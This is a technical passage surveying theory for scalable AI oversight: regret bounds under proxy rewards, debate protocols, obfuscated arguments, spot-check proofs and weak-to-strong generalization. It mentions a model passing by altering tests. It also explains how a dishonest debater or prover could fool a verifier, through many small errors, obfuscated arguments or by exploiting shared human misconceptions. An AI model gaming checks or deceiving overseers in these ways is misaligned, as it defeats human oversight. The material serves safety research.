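A jump in behavior isn't necessarily harmful. In the example with two answers, the policy switches completely but loses only 0.01. This generalizes. Suppose the proxy reward is within ε of the true reward in every state and for every action. Applying the bound for a fixed policy twice limits the regret, which is the true value lost by optimizing the proxy:

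1. The truly best policy scores at most ε/(1 − γ) lower under the proxy than under the true reward.
2. The chosen policy scores at least as high under the proxy as the truly best one does.
3. The chosen policy's true value is at most ε/(1 − γ) below its proxy value.

The regret is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however far the behavior jumps. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is at most 2, out of a possible total of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound holds without a Lipschitz reward, smooth dynamics or a unique best action.

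It does require the proxy's error to be small everywhere, and the failures that Xu discusses violate that premise. A program that passes only because the model altered the tests gets full marks from the grader but deserves almost none, so the proxy's error is nearly the whole range of the reward. Entropy regularization could make the change in behavior more gradual, but it would not correct the grader's score.

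A reward model can make such an error and still be accurate on average, as in the earlier example of one response in 10,000 with a spuriously high score. If that response should score 0 but scores 1, while all the others correctly score 0.9, the average error is 0.0001. Using this average as ε would give a regret bound of 0.0002 in this one-step problem, but the optimizer picks the bad response, so its regret is 0.9. The correct ε is the largest error, 1, which gives an uninformative bound of 2.

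Smoothness can help to turn a small average error into a small maximum error. If the proxy and the true reward are both Lipschitz, so is the difference between them, and a high peak in the error must then have wide sides that raise the average. Take inputs spread evenly over a unit cube, with distance measured by the largest difference in any coordinate, and let the error have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and an average size of 0.0001. On a line, the error can't exceed about 0.014 anywhere. In 20 dimensions it can reach 0.75, because a tall peak in a corner takes up very little of the volume. In a space with thousands of dimensions, average accuracy and a modest Lipschitz constant together still say little about the worst error. (Other theorems relate average error to regret without smoothness, by restricting where the policy can go.)

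### Is human value fragile?

An older dispute about AI raises a similar question, whether a small mistake in an AI system's values could ruin the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in his essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) that it could. In his view, human value has many components, and a powerful AI that lacks just one can make the future it shapes almost worthless. In his best-known example, a mind with every human value except the desire for novelty might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. He claims that more than one such omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

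Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, replied in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She thinks that examples like boredom show what happens when a component is removed entirely, and that they imply little about the smaller deviations she expects from systems trained on large amounts of data. She argues that human faces are also fragile by Yudkowsky's standard, since a face without a nose no longer looks normal. Yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose.

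The analogy is good evidence that machine learning can capture a complicated concept without leaving out a whole component, but weaker evidence about optimization. A generator produces typical faces, whereas a search for the image that a face detector rates highest can produce a pattern nobody would recognize as a face. Yudkowsky's scenario involves that kind of search, but over possible futures instead of images.

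The regret bound would support Grace's conclusion, even for a powerful optimizer, if the deviations she expects were small for every possible future. Training data can't establish that, because they come from ordinary cases. A learned value system without boredom might agree with people about nearly every ordinary day but be badly wrong about a single day repeated forever, so its largest error would be enormous even though its average error was tiny. Her argument is therefore strongest for AI systems that imitate typical human choices and weakest for systems that search widely for the highest-scoring option.

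## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

A bound on regret needs scores that are accurate everywhere, but people can't supply them for long outputs because they don't have time to check every decision in an automated research project or every clause of a long contract. AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, leaves most of the checking to a second AI system. One system defends an answer, the other attacks it, and they narrow their disagreement until a person can settle it by answering a short question.

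Several theorems state conditions under which the correct side wins the debate. Their smoothness premise limits how much the final verdict can change when the answers to individual questions change a little. It does not concern the wording of a response.

### Human judgment as an oracle

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no. Each question has a fixed probability of a yes, and repeated answers are independent. For example, if three quarters of raters think a study has a clear flaw, the oracle answers yes with probability 0.75 when asked whether the study has one.

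The task is a set of instructions M that takes T steps to carry out and consults the oracle. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws and analyze the rest. The oracle decides whether a flaw is clear, while the statistics are ordinary computation. The correct final answer is defined as yes if M would output yes with probability above 2/3, and no if that probability is below 1/3. The theorem doesn't cover cases in between.

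The debaters can work through all T steps because they predict human answers from what they learned in training. The verifier asks actual people and can ask them only a few questions. "Doubly efficient" means that an honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself, and the verifier needs far less. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) instead measures the verifier's work by how many bits of the debate transcript it must inspect.

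If the oracle always gave the same answer to the same question, the theorem would need no smoothness assumption. The first debater would write out every step, the second would point to a wrong one, and the verifier would check it with at most one question to a person. This works because any argument for a false conclusion must then contain at least one wrong step. When the oracle's answers are uncertain, such an argument may have no step that is clearly wrong. For example, the first debater could misstate a thousand probabilities by 0.001 each, and these errors are hard to detect individually but together may reverse the verdict.

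### The protocol for uncertain answers

The first debater claims that M outputs yes with probability at least 2/3, and the second disputes this. They go through the T steps in order:

1. The first debater states a probability p̂ that the current step gives a yes.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The protocol adds the two and drops the whole-number part, so the result is random if at least one debater is honest.
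3. If the result is at most p̂, the step counts as a yes, otherwise as a no.
4. The second debater may stop the debate and challenge p̂.
5. After a challenge, the verifier puts that one question to people r times. If the share of yes answers differs from p̂ by 1/(4d) or more, the first debater loses. Otherwise it wins.
6. If there is no challenge, the result of the last step is the verdict.

In the caffeine example, the first debater might exclude a study and state that people would call it flawed with probability 0.75. If the second debater challenges this, raters look only at that study. The random numbers prevent the first debater from stating an honest 0.75 and then choosing the outcome it prefers.

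The values of d and r depend on a constant K:

d = 150K (rounded up), r = 192 · d² · ln 100

### K-Lipschitz computations

Definition 6.1 of the paper calls M K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for every input and every other oracle O′,

|P(M outputs yes with O) − P(M outputs yes with O′)| < K · (largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of a yes to any one question).

The function maps the complete list of the judge's answer probabilities to the probability of a yes verdict. The definition never compares one question with another, so it avoids the problem with distances between texts. "Is this mushroom safe?" and "Is this mushroom unsafe?" can get opposite answers without raising K, which depends on how the instructions combine the answers.

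K is at most of order T for any computation with T steps. The bound follows from running M twice with the same random numbers, once with each oracle. If the oracles differ by at most δ on every question, the two runs diverge at any given step with probability at most δ. Over T steps they diverge with probability at most Tδ, so the chance of a yes verdict changes by at most Tδ.

By Theorem 6.2, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5. The number of questions to people is of order K² and doesn't depend on T. But the verifier could instead carry out the instructions once without a debate, which takes at most T questions and gives the correct verdict with probability above 2/3. The debate therefore saves human effort only if K² is well below T.

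The published constants raise the threshold much further. With K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 20 million, so a challenge takes fewer judgments than doing the whole task by hand only if the task needs more than about 20 million. With K = 10, r is a hundred times larger, about 2 billion.

K can vary greatly between simple voting rules. The table assumes 10,001 questions, which a verifier could ask directly, needing 10,001 answers.

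| Rule | K | Answers needed after a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, each answer yes with probability 0.7 | about 5 | 500 million |
| Majority vote, each answer yes with probability 0.503 | about 76 | 115 billion |
| Parity (yes if the number of yes answers is odd), all answers certain | about 10,000 | 2 quadrillion |

Overturning the first vote requires lowering every probability by about 0.2, and the verdict's probability can change by at most 1, so K is about 1/0.2 = 5. K stays near 5 for any large number of questions, so the debate would start to save effort at about 500 million questions, although a random sample of 100 answers would settle this particular vote without a debate. In the near tie, K grows in proportion to √T, which is the rate at which the savings disappear. Parity is the worst case. If each of 1,000 previously certain answers becomes wrong with probability 0.001,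 the parity is wrong about 43 percent of the time.

The constants may be larger than necessary. A version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, uses different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues tell readers in doubt to trust those. According to its documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version also requires the Lipschitz condition only for the input under debate, not for all inputs. But the number of answers needed can't fall very far while the verifier's tolerance stays at 1/(4d). With K = 1, the tolerance is 1/600, and estimating a probability near one half that precisely, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 350,000 answers.

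### What happens if K is too small

The developer has to choose K before the debate because K sets the tolerance. An honest second debater challenges p̂ only if p̂ differs from the debater's own estimate by at least 1/(2d), which is 1/300 for K = 1.

One example is a near tie among 10,001 answers in which the correct verdict is no, because a yes has a probability of just under 1/3. The real K is about 78, but the developer enters 1. The first debater can then raise every stated probability by almost 1/300 without being challenged, because an honest second debater challenges only gaps of at least 1/300. A challenge to any of these steps would expose the error, since the verifier's tolerance is only 1/600. The unchallenged increases raise the chance of a yes verdict to about 59 percent, although the theorem would limit it to 40 percent if K were correct.

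The guarantee still holds if K is set too high, but doubling K quadruples the number of answers needed. One can calculate K for votes, but there is no obvious way to find it for instructions in ordinary language, because the definition covers every possible change in the judge's answers, including answers to questions nobody has thought to ask.

K also limits the harm from slightly biased judges. If they overstate every probability by at most 0.01, the probability of a yes changes by at most 0.01 · K. The bound gives no useful protection against judges who are completely wrong about one kind of question, and the paper leaves open whether debate can tolerate such errors.

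### Obfuscated arguments

Doubly-efficient debate also requires the debaters to produce the whole argument in a form that people could check, which may be far too long. In recursive debate, the first debater breaks a claim into sub-claims, the second picks one to dispute, and they break that one down further. The debaters therefore expand only a small part of the argument, but the second debater has to know which part is wrong.

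In 2020, Beth Barnes described a way debate can fail, now called the obfuscated arguments problem. Let x be the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that x isn't prime, but no known efficient method finds its factors. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the candidate factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. Both debaters can establish that one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which, so the honest debater has to guess. If there are five rounds with ten intervals each, the honest debater reaches a false claim about once in 100,000 debates.

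The problem also emerged outside number theory, in Barnes's experiments with human debaters. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares it to reviewing a program whose logic is all in one giant function. The reviewer can be almost sure that the program has bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer may not know where they are either.

### Prover-estimator debate

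Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the second debater has to do. It no longer has to locate the flaw, only to state how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The first debater, called the prover, then has to point to a mistake in these probabilities. The second is called the estimator. A debate with d levels of sub-claims proceeds as follows:

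1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator states a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks the claim into q sub-claims.
3. The estimator states probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, turns these into a new probability for the original claim.
4. The prover bets that the estimator's earlier probability was too low or too high, or declines to bet. It wins or loses in proportion to the difference between the new probability and the earlier one.
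5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the debate continues with that one.
6. After the last level, a human judge decides the remaining sub-claim, which settles a final bet on the estimator's probability for it.

The stakes grow by a fixed factor from one bet to the next, and the last bet is for one point. The prover also receives a small initial reward, which is larger when the estimator's first probability more strongly favors the prover's answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

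In the primality example, the estimator can assign a very low probability to x being prime and a probability of 0.9 to each of ten intervals containing no factor. The prover has no better estimates, so it can't place a bet that wins on average.

### ρ-stability

These rules make an honest prover's task harder, because an estimator can reject a true claim by casting a little doubt on each of many sub-claims. The theorem therefore assumes that arguments for true claims are stable. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever the estimator's probability for every sub-claim is within ε of the truth, its probability for the conclusion is within ρε of the truth. This is a Lipschitz condition around the correct answers, with constant ρ. Unlike K, which describes a whole computation, ρ describes a single level of the argument. The human judge's answer to each question is fixed here, and the probabilities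 instead express the estimator's uncertainty about that answer.

In the paper's example about studies of a drug, ρ is 4. A majority vote has this value when two thirds of the studies support the drug, because at least one sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, must be wrong to overturn the vote. If the estimator gives each supporting study a 1 percent chance of being wrong, it can therefore give the conclusion at most a 4 percent chance of being wrong.

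For an argument that requires all 100 of its sub-claims to be true, ρ is 100. The estimator can assign probability 1 to exactly one sub-claim being false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each sub-claim then has a probability of 0.99, but the conclusion has a probability of zero.

Theorem 6.1 has two parts:

- **Completeness:** A prover that answers correctly, can resolve every sub-claim and has a ρ-stable decomposition earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator.
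- **Soundness:** Against any prover, some estimator limits the average reward to (share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation.

Stability is not a stated premise of the second part. Brown-Cohen and Irving summarize this by saying that stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety.

### The bets in numbers

A small example shows where stability enters. Suppose ρ = 4, there is one level of sub-claims, and the main claim is true. The initial reward is at most 1/16, the first bet has a stake of 1/4, and the final bet has a stake of 1. If the estimator honestly assigns the main claim a probability of 1, the prover receives 1/16.

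Now suppose the estimator states 0.6. This lowers the prover's initial reward by 0.025, to 0.0375. The prover bets that 0.6 is too low. If the estimator then states accurate probabilities for the sub-claims, the conclusion's probability rises to 1, and the prover wins 1/4 · 0.4 = 0.1. If the estimator instead keeps the conclusion at 0.6, stability means it must be wrong by at least 0.1 about some sub-claim. The prover picks that sub-claim, the judge confirms it, and the prover wins 0.1 on the final bet. Either way, the prover ends up with 0.1375, so the false estimate leaves the estimator 0.075 worse off.

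Without stability, the estimator benefits from the false estimate. For example, with the same stakes, the true claim might rest on 100 sub-claims that must all hold. If the estimator gives the claim a probability of zero and each sub-claim 0.99, the prover gets no initial reward and finds no inconsistency to bet on. The prover wins only 0.01 on the final bet, compared with the 0.0625 it would have earned with a stable argument.

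If the claim is false because one of the 100 sub-claims is false, and neither debater can tell which, the estimator can give the same estimates without losing on average. The prover picks a sub-claim at random, and it is true 99 percent of the time, as the estimator stated, so the bet's average payoff is zero. The estimator has therefore rejected the false claim even though neither side has a stable argument. But it treated the true claim in almost the same way, and only a reward of 0.01 separates the two cases.

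Setting ρ = 100 would restore the guarantee for the true claim, but the guaranteed reward would be only 1/100², or 0.0001. Greater depth has a similar effect. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the gap in average reward between a prover that is always right and one that is always wrong is 1/4⁶ = 1/4096, before subtracting η. If rewards in single debates vary by about a point, developers need roughly 17 million debates to detect a gap that small.

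The estimator may also need a lot of computation, since the proof's bound on it contains the factors 2^(3q) and 1/η². Ten sub-claims per level make the first factor about a billion, and η has to be well below 1/4096 for the gap to remain. The estimator's computation is therefore comparable to the prover's only if there are few sub-claims per level. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but nobody can use its method to build one, because the method requires the correct answers. Developers have to hope that ordinary training will find an equally good one.

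Soundness also holds only on average over questions and against a fixed prover. In practice, developers would have to keep the estimator's training ahead of the prover's, and the paper recommends several updates to the estimator for each update to the prover. The two systems also need similar abilities. In the discussion of the 2025 post, Irving says that if the prover is much stronger, developers should expect arguments the estimator can't defend against.

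### The error in the first version

The numbers above come from the revised paper of July 2026. The first version's main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities where the proof needed marginal ones. A marginal probability is the overall chance that a study is sound, and a conditional probability is that chance given the results for earlier studies.

Suppose nine sound studies all support a drug and a majority vote decides the verdict. The old definition allowed every conditional probability to be off by at most 0.1. At worst, each study then fails with probability 0.1 regardless of the others, and five or more fail together with probability 0.0009, so the vote is extremely stable by this definition.

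But the rules let the estimator group failures together, for example by stating that with probability 0.18 a random five of the nine studies are wrong, and that otherwise all nine are sound. Each study's marginal probability is off by only 0.1, but the conclusion's is off by 0.18. The old definition did not cover this case, because some conditional probabilities are off by much more than 0.1. However, those large errors appear only after an earlier study has come out as wrong, which is rare, so the prover seldom gets a chance to bet against them.

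The first version assumed a ρ below 1, which would make errors shrink on the way from the sub-claims to the conclusion. Under the corrected definition, ρ cannot be below 1 if the sub-claims matter at all, because the estimator can always give estimates in which the errors needed to overturn the conclusion occur together. In the example, ρ is 1.8. The revised theorem allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each level, which is why the guaranteed reward shrinks so quickly with depth.

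A developer who tests an argument by varying each sub-claim independently may conclude that a vote is very robust even when the sub-claims share a source of error, such as a faulty dataset behind several studies.

### Should we distrust delicate arguments?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that stability is a natural requirement when the evidence is fuzzy. If a conclusion depends on the exact probability of a single sub-claim that people can judge only roughly, the conclusion is unreliable even if it is true. Scientists apply a similar standard when they repeat a meta-analysis, leaving out each study in turn.

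This is a good argument for literature reviews and other cases in which many observations bear on the same question. It is weaker for mathematics, software and law, where a correct result often depends on every part being correct. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate opens with the example of legal drafting, citing misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. If a contract is sound only when all of its clauses are sound, the argument for it is of the most delicate kind, because a flaw in any one clause defeats it.

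Barnes made this objection in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She pointed out that the definition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original account of obfuscated arguments. In her view, the difficulty had always been telling honest but delicate arguments from obfuscated ones, since it is easy to reject both.

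The corrected definition no longer excludes such proofs outright, but it guarantees no advantage over checking a step at random. Repeatedly halving a proof of 4,096 steps takes 12 levels. Each division produces two sub-claims that must both be true, so ρ is 2 and the guaranteed reward is 1/2¹³, or 1/8192. This is less than the 1/4096 chance of finding a single flawed step by checking one at random.

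The 2025 post proposed making arguments more stable by backing each judgment with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. It acknowledged that people would need some reason to believe the evidence is independent. Under the corrected definition, voting doesn't help a proof whose steps must all hold, even if the evidence is independent. A proof with ten such steps has ρ = 10. If nine studies support each step, ρ rises to 18, since the estimator may treat the five studies needed to overturn a step as failing together.

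True claims that have only delicate proofs will therefore be rejected, or accepted only after almost as much work as checking everything. If training doesn't bring the prover's average reward up to the guaranteed level, developers at least know that they can't rely on its answers. But the training may still do harm, because a prover that gets no reward for correct but delicate arguments has an incentive to give answers that are easier to support.

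### A lower bound on what debate can do

The stability requirement is more than a weakness of one proof, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues show in their revised paper that the smallest ρ for which a decomposition is stable equals its fractional block sensitivity, a known quantity in the theory of computation. One can calculate it from the rule for combining the sub-claims, together with the first debater's answers to them. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) build a new protocol on this result in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

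In the protocol, the first debater answers all the sub-claims. The second debater then calculates ρ. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise, the second debater picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. A human judge decides the last sub-claim.

For example, the first debater might claim that 66 of 99 papers support a modeling assumption. If a majority of the 99 don't support it, at least 17 of those 66 sub-claims must be false. The second debater can then pick one of the 66 at random and find a false sub-claim about a quarter of the time, without knowing in advance which ones are false. If the first debater claims that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one error is enough to reverse the majority, and ρ is 50.

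With ρ = 4 and five levels, a single debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/4⁵ = 1/1024. Repeating the debate about 3,100 times raises this to 95 percent, and a person answers one question each time. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, the full tree has about 9.5 billion sub-claims at the bottom level.

This guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate because it holds for every question, not only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. However, the guarantee covers only the verdict, and Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict doesn't determine what else the debaters convey. The protocol also handles delicate arguments no better than prover-estimator debate does, since a true claim loses if it has no decomposition below the limit on ρ.

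Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If an argument has five levels, each with a ρ of at least 4, reaching the correct verdict with probability 0.9 takes at least 0.8 · 4⁵ (about 820) consultations of human judgment. This count includes both the questions people answer and the judgments an honest second debater has to predict. It is therefore consistent with the 2023 result for certain answers, where the verifier asks a single question but the second debater has to examine the whole argument.

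The proof resembles the one about finding a hidden dip in a function. With too few consultations, some set of changed answers would reverse the conclusion and probably go unnoticed. The proof treats human judgment as a black box and assumes that every question at the bottom of the tree is different. Classical interactive proofs, which use a single prover, avoid such limits by working with the code of the computation they check. Li and colleagues consider this implausible for human judgment, but leave open whether some weaker knowledge of how people judge would be enough.

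## Proofs and training labels that tolerate some wrong answers

Debate needs two AI systems of similar ability, with at least one arguing for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on this, so the method in *How to Avoid Debate* uses only one system, the prover. The prover claims that a long computation that depends on people's answers to many questions ends in a yes, and a verifier checks the claim by asking people a few of those questions. The guarantee assumes that a few wrong answers can't change the verdict, whereas the debate theorems assume a K-Lipschitz computation or a ρ-stable argument. A theory of how a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor's faulty labels relies on a similar assumption.

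### ε-robust computations

A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever someone alters at most a fraction ε of the answers it receives. Suppose a system receives a yes-or-no answer on whether each of 10,000 studies supports a drug, then reports whether a majority do. If 4,000 studies support the drug, someone would have to alter 1,001 answers to produce a false yes, so the result is robust at ε = 0.1. If 4,990 support it, altering 11 answers is enough, so ε can be at most 0.001.

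This amounts to a Lipschitz condition around the correct answers. Let the output be 0 or 1, and let the distance between two lists of answers be the fraction of entries that differ. The output can then change only at a distance above ε from the correct answers, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 1/ε, or 100 for ε = 0.01.

Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so one altered answer can change many of them. The definition counts only the alteration and assumes correct answers to the new questions that result. A computation that depends on a single early answer is therefore not robust, even if a million more questions follow.

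Chen and colleagues require the computation to be robust on every possible input, which a majority vote can't satisfy because some inputs are near ties. But their proof uses robustness only for inputs on which the claim is false, and *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) requires it only for those inputs. A true claim passes the check whether or not the computation is robust.

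A developer who misjudges robustness and sets ε too high may accept a false claim. This is more dangerous than a mistake about stability in prover-estimator debate, where an unstable argument can cause a true claim to be rejected.

### Why some premise is necessary

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, prove that no protocol of this kind works for all computations. Their hard case is parity, where the verdict depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd.

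Suppose there are 10,000 questions and the verifier asks 100 of them. A dishonest prover picks one question at random, pretends its answer is the opposite of the real one, and otherwise behaves exactly as an honest prover would if that answer were correct. The verdict is wrong, but the verifier can detect this only by asking that question, which happens at most 1 percent of the time. If the verifier always accepts honest proofs, it accepts this false one at least 99 percent of the time. The result holds even if the two sides exchange many messages and the prover has limited computing power.

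The proof represents human judgment as an oracle, a black box whose answers are random, so the verifier can't infer one answer from the others. Real judgments have patterns, and the theorem might not apply to a protocol that exploited them. It does apply to protocols that treat the judge as a black box, so they need an additional assumption to avoid the result. Robustness is one such assumption, but *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) points out that assuming an honest opponent or digitally signed answers also works.

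### The spot check

If the claim is false and the computation is ε-robust, any record of questions and answers that leads to a yes must contain more than a fraction ε of wrong answers. With ε = 0.01, a random sample of 200 entries misses all of them at most 13 percent of the time, whether the record has ten thousand entries or ten billion. The verifier must also prevent the prover from tailoring the record to the sample. When no question depends on an earlier answer, the protocol works as follows:

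1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question and answer.
2. The two sides run an interactive proof of proximity. This is a test in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long record, and which a record will probably fail unless it is within a fraction ε of one that leads to a yes. At the end, the verifier names the entries it wants to see.
3. The prover sends those entries. The verifier puts each of the questions to a person and rejects the claim if any answer differs.
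4. The prover shows, with a standard interactive proof, that the instructions really produce those questions. No human judgment is needed for this, because the questions depend only on the input.

Steps 3 and 4 force the prover to send entries from the true record. If the claim is false, robustness means the true record is far from every record that leads to a yes, so it will probably fail the proximity test.

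Step 4 no longer works if, for example, a reviewer's answer determines the follow-up question, because finding the right question then requires human judgment. Chen and colleagues sort such questions into d levels, each depending only on earlier levels, and run a proximity test for every level, from the last to the first. But a test shows only that some record close to the true one produces the later questions. Even if the final verdict is robust, several nearby records may produce different questions, and the prover could switch between them. The prover therefore has to send a checksum of each level at the start, a short string computed from the record and designed so that no two records close to the true one share it.

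A cryptographic version is simpler. The prover commits to the whole record with a hash tree, which lets it reveal single entries later but not change them. The prover also gives a short proof that the record leads to a yes. The verifier then checks random entries. This version is secure only against provers that can't break the cryptography.

| Protocol | Questions put to people | With ε = 0.01 |
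|---|---|---|
| No question depends on an earlier answer | order of σ/ε | order of 1,000 for σ = 10 |
| Questions in d levels | order of σd/ε, times logarithmic factors | order of 5,000 for σ = 10, d = 5 |
| Cryptographic version | 2/ε | 200 |
| Low-degree oracle | 1 | 1 (no robustness needed) |

The chance of accepting a false claim is at most 2^(−σ) in the first two rows, or about 0.1 percent for σ = 10. For the cryptographic version, the theorem guarantees only that this chance is at most one half. By the calculation in its proof, checking 700 entries instead of 200 would lower this bound to about 0.1 percent.

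If the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, debate needs at most one human answer. The single-prover protocols need more because they have no opponent, and they also depend on the judge being consistent. If people answered 1 percent of questions differently the second time, an honest prover would fail at least one of 200 checks about 87 percent of the time. A practical version would have to tolerate some mismatches, and it would take more questions to tell whether they came from human inconsistency or a dishonest prover.

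Goldwasser and Kalai remove the conversation between prover and verifier. The prover writes a single short proof, which the verifier checks using on the order of λ/ε questions, where λ sets the strength of the cryptography. A secret key hides which answers the verifier will check. They also prove that robustness isn't enough if anyone can check the proof by a fixed public procedure with few questions and a short public setup. Their counterexample is a simple majority vote.

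The method can also update the proof as a computation continues, which would suit an AI agent that works for days. But a robust final verdict doesn't make the intermediate results robust, so a developer who wants to certify an intermediate result needs robustness at that point too. For example, the outcome of a vote may stay the same despite a hundred wrong answers, even though each one changes the exact running count.

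### Low-degree and signed oracles

Chen and colleagues also offer a protocol that works for any computation but makes a strong assumption about the oracle. The oracle's answers must be the values of a low-degree polynomial over a finite field, a finite number system in which one can add, multiply and divide. Two different polynomials of degree at most D agree on at most D points, so a polynomial that gives even one wrong answer is wrong almost everywhere.

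The prover encodes its questions as a polynomial G, where G(i) is question number i, and its answers as a polynomial F. It commits to both and proves that the verdict follows from them. The verifier picks a random point u, asks the oracle one question, G(u), and checks whether the answer is F(u). With 10,000 questions, an oracle of degree 100 and a field of 2^128 elements, a false F passes with probability at most about 3 · 10^(−33).

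This premise is close to the opposite of smoothness, because under it a small lie changes answers everywhere. It also blocks the parity attack, since no other low-degree polynomial differs from the oracle in just one answer. But it doesn't suit human judgment, because G(u) is usually a meaningless string for which a person has no answer. Any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, but someone trustworthy has to calculate the value at each new point, which generally requires every entry in the database.

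If answers are signed, the prover can't invent a judgment because it can't forge the signature. Goldwasser and Kalai show that a verifier can then check even a parity computation without asking any questions. However, the prover needs a signature for every answer it uses, so a person must already have answered each of those questions. Signatures therefore suit databases and laboratories, but they don't reduce how much human judgment a task needs.

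### Does repetition make human judgment robust?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness natural for human judgment because people make mistakes, and a verdict that a few mistakes could overturn doesn't mean much. They suggest that rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust, but leave formalizing this to future work.

Repetition doesn't help with the paper's opening example, a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If one of 100 clauses is bad and each clause is judged once, altering one answer in 100 produces a false yes. If nine people judge each clause, altering five answers in 900 is enough, so the fraction that must be altered falls from 1 percent to 0.56 percent. With ε = 4/900, the cryptographic protocol would ask 450 questions, while a verifier could have every clause judged once with 100. The verdict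 would be robust only if a single flaw affected many answers, for instance because every reviewer read the whole contract, but the protocol is meant to avoid that much human work.

Majority votes do help if the verdict already tolerates some errors and people err independently. If each of nine people is wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong on about 0.09 percent of questions, well below the 1 percent that ε = 0.01 allows.

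Shared errors remove this advantage. If a common misconception misleads everyone on 5 percent of the questions, the majority is wrong on at least 500 of the 10,000, however many people vote. Rephrasing the question is unlikely to help, because people usually hold the same misconception however the question is worded. The protocol can't detect the problem, since it counts whatever the oracle answers as correct. A prover trained to get its claims accepted has an incentive to find outputs on which people err together, so shared errors may be more common on its outputs than on ordinary cases. The claim is therefore plausible for careless slips but not for common misconceptions.

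### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Developers also need labels for training, and on tasks that people find hard, those labels will contain errors. A strong model trained on a weaker teacher's labels often becomes more accurate than the teacher, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains this effect by assuming that the strong model gives similar inputs the same label. The model then can't copy one of the teacher's errors without also mislabeling similar inputs that the teacher got right, so copying errors makes it fit its training labels worse.

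The theory needs three definitions:

- **Neighborhood:** The inputs that count as similar to a given one, such as fluent paraphrases of a text or all texts within some distance in an embedding space.
- **Average-case robustness:** For a random input and a random neighbor, the student gives different labels with probability at most γ. This is much weaker than a Lipschitz condition, because every input may still have some neighbor that fools the student.
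- **Expansion:** Take any sufficiently large set of correctly labeled inputs that a student could get right. The share of mislabeled inputs with a neighbor in that set must be more than c times the set's share of all correctly labeled inputs. With c = 0.8, a set containing half of the correctly labeled inputs must have neighbors among more than 40 percent of the mislabeled ones.

For inputs with the same true label, let α be the teacher's error rate and R the share of inputs on which the student isn't robust. Under some further conditions, the student's error rate is at most

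(rate of disagreement with the teacher) + α · (1 − 3c/2) + R · 2α/(1 − 2α)

Suppose the teacher is wrong 20 percent of the time, c = 0.8, and the student disagrees with the teacher on 15 percent of inputs. If the student is robust everywhere, its error rate is at most 11 percent. With R = 0.1, the bound rises to 17.7 percent, and once R reaches about 0.135, the bound no longer guarantees any improvement over the teacher.

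R can be large even if the student is robust on average. Suppose an input counts as robust if the student's label changes for at most 10 percent of its neighbors. A student that changes its label for 2 percent of random neighboring pairs could then have R as high as 0.2. The formula would give 24 percent, and the theorem might not apply, because in this example it requires that the student disagree with the teacher or fail to be robust on no more than 32 percent of inputs. A more tolerant definition of robustness lowers R, but expansion must then hold even after a larger fraction of the links between neighbors is removed.

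Lang and colleagues prove a similar bound for inputs that the teacher doesn't label. A lack of robustness raises this bound more. With α = 0.2, each percentage point of R adds 1.33 points, compared with 0.67 for labeled inputs.

### A test on movie reviews

Lang and colleagues used IMDb movie reviews to check whether expansion occurs in real data. The teacher was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible" and negative if it occurred less often. It left other reviews unlabeled. The student was a linear classifier on embeddings from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model. A paraphrasing model and GPT-4 generated neighbors. The table covers the reviews that the rule labeled and shows the student's worst result from five training runs.

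| Reviews | Measured c | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

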